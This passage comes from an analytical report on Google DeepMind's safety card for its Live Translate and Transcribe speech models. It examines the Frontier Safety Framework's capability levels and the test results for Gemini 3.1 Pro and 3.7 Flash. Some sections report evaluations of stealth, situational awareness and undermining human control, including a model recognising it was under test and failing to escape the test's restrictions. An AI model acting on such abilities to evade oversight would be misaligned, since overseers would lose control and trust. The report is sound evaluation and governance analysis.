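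OpenAI published more on such risks in its GPT-4o system card of August 2024. It reported that the model, which held spoken conversations, had in rare cases unintentionally imitated the user's voice during testing. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices, added a classifier to catch any other voice, and published how well the classifier worked. It also tested whether the model would refuse to identify people by their voices, and ran safety prompts in audio as well as in text. Google couldn't simply copy the voice test, because Live Translate is meant to follow the speaker's voice, but it could have repeated its text-based safety tests with audio.

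Google DeepMind has a reasonable case for a short card, although it doesn't argue it at length. It describes its cards as a source of "essential information" and says that the Gemini 3 Pro card contains more of it than earlier cards did, to help developers build responsible applications. Keeping the full description in one place saves the company from having to keep many copies consistent, and a narrow model without tools doesn't need every test that a general-purpose model does. This reasoning works well for hardware or data filtering but badly for risks that come from producing speech, because the base model doesn't produce speech.

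### The status of the card since August

In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's index still listed the Gemini 3.5 Audio card with a date of 26 August. The company had since published a card, dated 24 September, for a newer group of speech models called Gemini 3.8 Audio. That group does not include Live Translate, which was still the translation model on the company's product page.

It is unclear whether Live Translate has left the preview stage. In November, Google DeepMind's product page listed it under "General Availability", in the same table as two of the new 3.8 models. Google (2026) had announced general availability for those two in its release notes of 15 September. In the latest copies of the technical documentation, which are from September, Google's developer page offered only a version of Live Translate whose name ends in "preview", last updated in June, and Google's cloud documentation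 gave the launch stage as "Preview". The model may have left preview between September and November, or the product page may be wrong.

Transcribe had a similar discrepancy on its first day. The launch post described a public preview, while Google's developer changelog listed both transcription models as generally available. The difference matters to businesses because providers commonly change or withdraw preview models at shorter notice. The card gives no release stage for any of the three models.

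## Frontier safety: the conclusion drawn from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash

In both versions of the card, Google DeepMind also considers more serious harms, such as help with a chemical attack or a major cyber attack. It gives no test results on these dangers for the speech models, and instead bases its conclusion about Live Translate and Transcribe on its tests of other Gemini models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the rules for such tests. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was in force when both versions of the card appeared.

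### Critical levels, tracked levels and alert thresholds

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so.

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower and concern significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google DeepMind updated in April 2026, give the purpose as spotting "potential less extreme risks sooner". Only two of the four risk domains have a TCL:

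| Domain | TCL | CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | helps the same people enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Cyber | none | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | none | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with added harm at a severe scale (exploratory) |
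| Machine learning research and misalignment | is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

An alert threshold is a test result chosen to fall slightly below a critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind runs its full tests at intervals, and crossing the threshold is a warning that a successor model could reach the CCL before the next round. The company then assesses how close the model is to the CCL and plans a response, usually more safeguards. If it judges the model still far from the CCL, it may simply move the threshold.

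In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, distinguishes TCLs from alert thresholds. Both lie below a CCL, but a TCL marks a harm that matters in itself, while an alert threshold gives early notice of a worse one. The reviewer welcomes the TCLs but objects that Google never explains what separates a significant CBRN risk from a severe one in practice.

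### When a model needs its own full assessment

Section 1.3.2 of the framework sets out when Google must run a full test, called a critical capability assessment. The test centers on "early warning evaluations" aimed at specific threats. In one kind, experts try to get the model to give instructions for a weapon and compare its answers with what they could find on the web.

A new frontier model needs the full assessment before its first release outside Google, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

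To find out, Google DeepMind runs a less intensive check, a "material capability change assessment", which compares the new version with the last one that had the full test. The check draws on the model's provenance, size, modality (the kinds of input and output it handles) and scores on general benchmarks. It may also include lightweight versions of the early warning evaluations.

Live Translate's origin is reassuring because its base model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a full assessment. Google hasn't disclosed Live Translate's size or published general benchmark scores for it. Modality is the only factor that clearly changed, since Gemini 3 Pro can't generate speech.

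It isn't clear which rule applies to Live Translate. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so Live Translate would count as a version of Gemini 3 Pro if Google made it by training that model further. But the framework defines frontier models as general systems that can do a wide range of tasks, and a translator hardly fits that description. For models that aren't on the frontier, Google says only that it "may" run the less extensive check. Either way, Google could release Live Translate without a full assessment, as long as any check it ran found no worrying change.

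### The June and August arguments

The argument in the June version, as Google DeepMind gives it, has two premises:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested with its extended reasoning mode, Deep Think, did not reach any CCL.
2. Live Translate is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.
3. Therefore Live Translate is unlikely to reach any CCL.

In August, Google DeepMind added a second tested model and changed the comparison:

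1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach any TCL or CCL.
2. Compared with them, none of the three speech models has meaningful new capabilities relevant to these levels, or performs materially better with respect to frontier safety.
3. Therefore none of the speech models is likely to reach any CCL.

The August argument is better. A model can be less capable overall and still be more capable at one dangerous thing, and the June premise doesn't rule this out. The August premise is about the dangerous abilities themselves, in words close to those of section 1.3.2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* had used "less capable" for an earlier model, but its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, already made the narrower comparison. The company returned to the older wording in June for Live Translate.

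In June the company justified choosing 3.1 Pro by calling it the most generally capable model at the time. That is debatable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash beats 3.1 Pro on nine of ten measures in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a card from July, though most of these measures concern coding and office work. But the argument holds as long as a tested model is at least as dangerous as the speech models, even if it isn't the most capable.

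### Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, mostly in Deep Think mode. In the CBRN domain, the model gave accurate and actionable information, but its instructions for critical stages weren't novel or complete enough to significantly help an attacker with few resources. The model stayed below the alert threshold.

In the cyber domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. The card reports an increase over Gemini 3 Pro without giving a score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) does give figures for the earlier model, which solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one version of the company's hacking benchmark but completed none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Deep Think didn't help 3.1 Pro here, and the model did considerably worse with it than without it once the testers accounted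 for the extra computation.

For manipulation, the testers compared the model's success at changing beliefs with a baseline without AI. The highest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. This means the odds of someone changing their mind were 3.6 times the baseline odds, so the share of people who did so rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20 people in 100 change their minds without AI, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, or about 47 people in 100.

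For machine learning research, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that Wijk and colleagues introduced in 2024. Scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and a human reference solution gets 1. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The script originally took 300 seconds. The human solution cut this to 94 seconds, and 3.1 Pro cut it to 47.

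Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 across all tasks, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. An average above 1 is impressive, but the tasks have a clear goal and a score to improve, whereas researchers must often decide what is worth trying. Google DeepMind placed the result below the alert threshold but did not give the threshold in the card.

The last group of tests concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The model was about as good at stealth as Gemini 3 Pro. It was better at working out its own situation, and succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on other challenges were uneven, and it stayed below the alert threshold.

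### Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash

The second tested model came closer to a critical level in one domain. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, the model reached the alert threshold for both CBRN and cyber, though no TCL or CCL:

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | below the alert threshold | alert threshold reached, TCL and CCL not reached |
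| Cyber | alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | below the alert threshold | below the alert threshold |
| Machine learning research | below the alert threshold | below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment | below the alert threshold | TCL not reached |

In the CBRN tests, some experts got accurate and actionable information from 3.7 Flash for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind still concluded "with reasonable confidence" that the model had not reached the CCL, because average scores were modest and the model provided certain details only when an expert steered it.

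This result is hard to reconcile with the TCL. The TCL covers lesser harm than the CCL, so a model would presumably pass it before coming close to the CCL. Yet Google DeepMind places 3.7 Flash near the CCL and below the TCL. It explains that the model lacks the "actionable depth" to complete "priority harm journeys", although some experts had obtained actionable information for a full journey. The two levels may rest on different scenarios, or the company may give more weight to what a non-expert could achieve. The GovAI reviewer's complaint about the line between significant and severe harm applies here. The card refers to a separate framework report on Gemini 3.7, which might resolve the matter, but no copy was found.

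In manipulation studies with human participants, 3.7 Flash had some influence on beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such tests may understate what a model can do. In machine learning research, 3.7 Flash could finish individual coding tasks but couldn't link them into a whole project without human help. It could also correctly recognise that it was being tested, but couldn't get around the test's restrictions.

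### The comparison with the speech models

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide what it calls a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of tests won't reach the CCL. It can't make that assumption for cyber, where both tested models crossed the threshold, or for CBRN, where 3.7 Flash did. In these two domains, the conclusion about the speech models depends on the premise that they are no more capable than the tested models.

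Google DeepMind relied on 3.1 Pro's results in much the same way for its general-purpose models 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but it ran additional cyber tests on each new model because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. Neither version of the audio card mentions such tests.

The omission is easy to defend for a translation model. Google's developer page lists function calling (operating other software), code execution (running programs the model has written) and thinking (reasoning before answering) as "not supported" for Live Translate. Somebody who wants help breaking into a network needs a model that can write code, run it, read the error message and try again. If they ask Live Translate for this help in Spanish, or for a nerve agent recipe, it should only translate the request into English.

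The transcription models would write the request down. Transcribe can pass a spoken command to another Gemini model, but that model carries it out, so its safety assessment is the relevant one.

These are limits of the product, and the network behind it may still hold much of Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge. But Gemini 3 Pro went through the full suite of tests in November 2025 and reached no CCL. Outside testers found that on chemical and biological questions it might save trained users time, but it gave others little help and sometimes hindered them. Further training on speech and translation is unlikely to have made the speech models better at virology or hacking. It's odd that Google DeepMind didn't use this argument from the base model, which is more direct than the one in either version of the card, since 3.1 Pro is a sibling of the speech models and 3.7 Flash is a more distant relative.

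The comparison is the weakest part of the published argument, because in both versions Google DeepMind writes "our assessments have shown" but names no test and gives no score. It is also unclear how to measure Live Translate's general capability. Most benchmarks consist of questions, and a translator that works properly repeats each question in another language. It would score close to zero because it doesn't answer questions, and the score would reveal little about what it has learned. Testing an internal version that does answer questions would be more informative, and Google could have stated in one sentence of the card whether it ran such a test. The GovAI reviewer criticises the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability, and that criticism applies well to this comparison.

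### Manipulation and the synthetic voice

Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash output only text, so their results provide little evidence on how a synthetic voice affects listeners. Speech output is the main thing that Live Translate adds to its base model. A warm, fluent voice with the speaker's own intonation might persuade people more than the same words on a screen, or less if the delay or a sudden change of voice makes them suspicious.

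The gap matters less than it seems for the CCL on manipulation, which requires a model to have manipulative capabilities of its own that are strong enough to change beliefs systematically. With Live Translate, the speaker rather than the model chooses the arguments, notices the listener's doubts and decides what to say next, and a faithful translation is about as manipulative as the original.

Live Translate could let a fraudster who speaks only English telephone pensioners in Poland or Brazil and sound natural to them. Each call still needs a person to do the talking, which limits the scale. A chatbot could replace that person, but one that already speaks Polish wouldn't need Live Translate. So Live Translate probably makes some existing frauds easier without bringing anyone much closer to severe harm. Google leaves risks below that level to its other safety practices, for which the audio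 card mostly refers to the text-based tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

The August version would still be stronger if it dealt with the voice explicitly. Modality is one of the four factors in Google DeepMind's check, and the one on which the speech models differ most from the models it tested. A simple experiment could play people the same sales pitch, either through Live Translate or in the original with subtitles, and compare how many in each group agree to buy.

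### The link to version 3 and the missing TCL assessment

The June version of the card links to version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), although version 3.1 had been out for about seven weeks when Google launched Live Translate. The older link is probably a leftover, since the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash had linked to version 3.1 in May. It does match the evidence, because Google DeepMind tested 3.1 Pro under version 3.0. But version 3.0 has no TCLs, and the June conclusion doesn't mention them, so Google DeepMind made no public claim in June about Live Translate and the TCLs, even though the version of the framework then in force included them.

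The August version states that 3.1 Pro reached no TCL, but Google DeepMind published that model's results in February, two months before it introduced TCLs. No later assessment of 3.1 Pro against the TCLs has turned up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version of the model's card, still listed only CCLs in early June, and the July card for 3.6 Flash mentions only CCLs when it cites 3.1 Pro. At the end of July, the only full safety report listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page was for Gemini 3 Pro.

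The claim is probably still true. Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as good at stealth as 3.1 Pro and better at working out its situation, but it didn't reach the TCL for these abilities. It also came closer to the CBRN CCL than 3.1 Pro had, without reaching the TCL. If Google's judgement of 3.7 Flash is right, 3.1 Pro should fall below both TCLs. Google may also have run the assessment without publishing it.

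The premises of the August argument cover both TCLs and CCLs, but its conclusion is only that the speech models are unlikely to reach a CCL. The same premises would support the same conclusion about TCLs, so Google DeepMind may just have kept the last clause from an older card. The omission matters because, under the framework, Google accepts a model's risk without further steps only if the model has reached neither a TCL nor a CCL. A model at a TCL needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.
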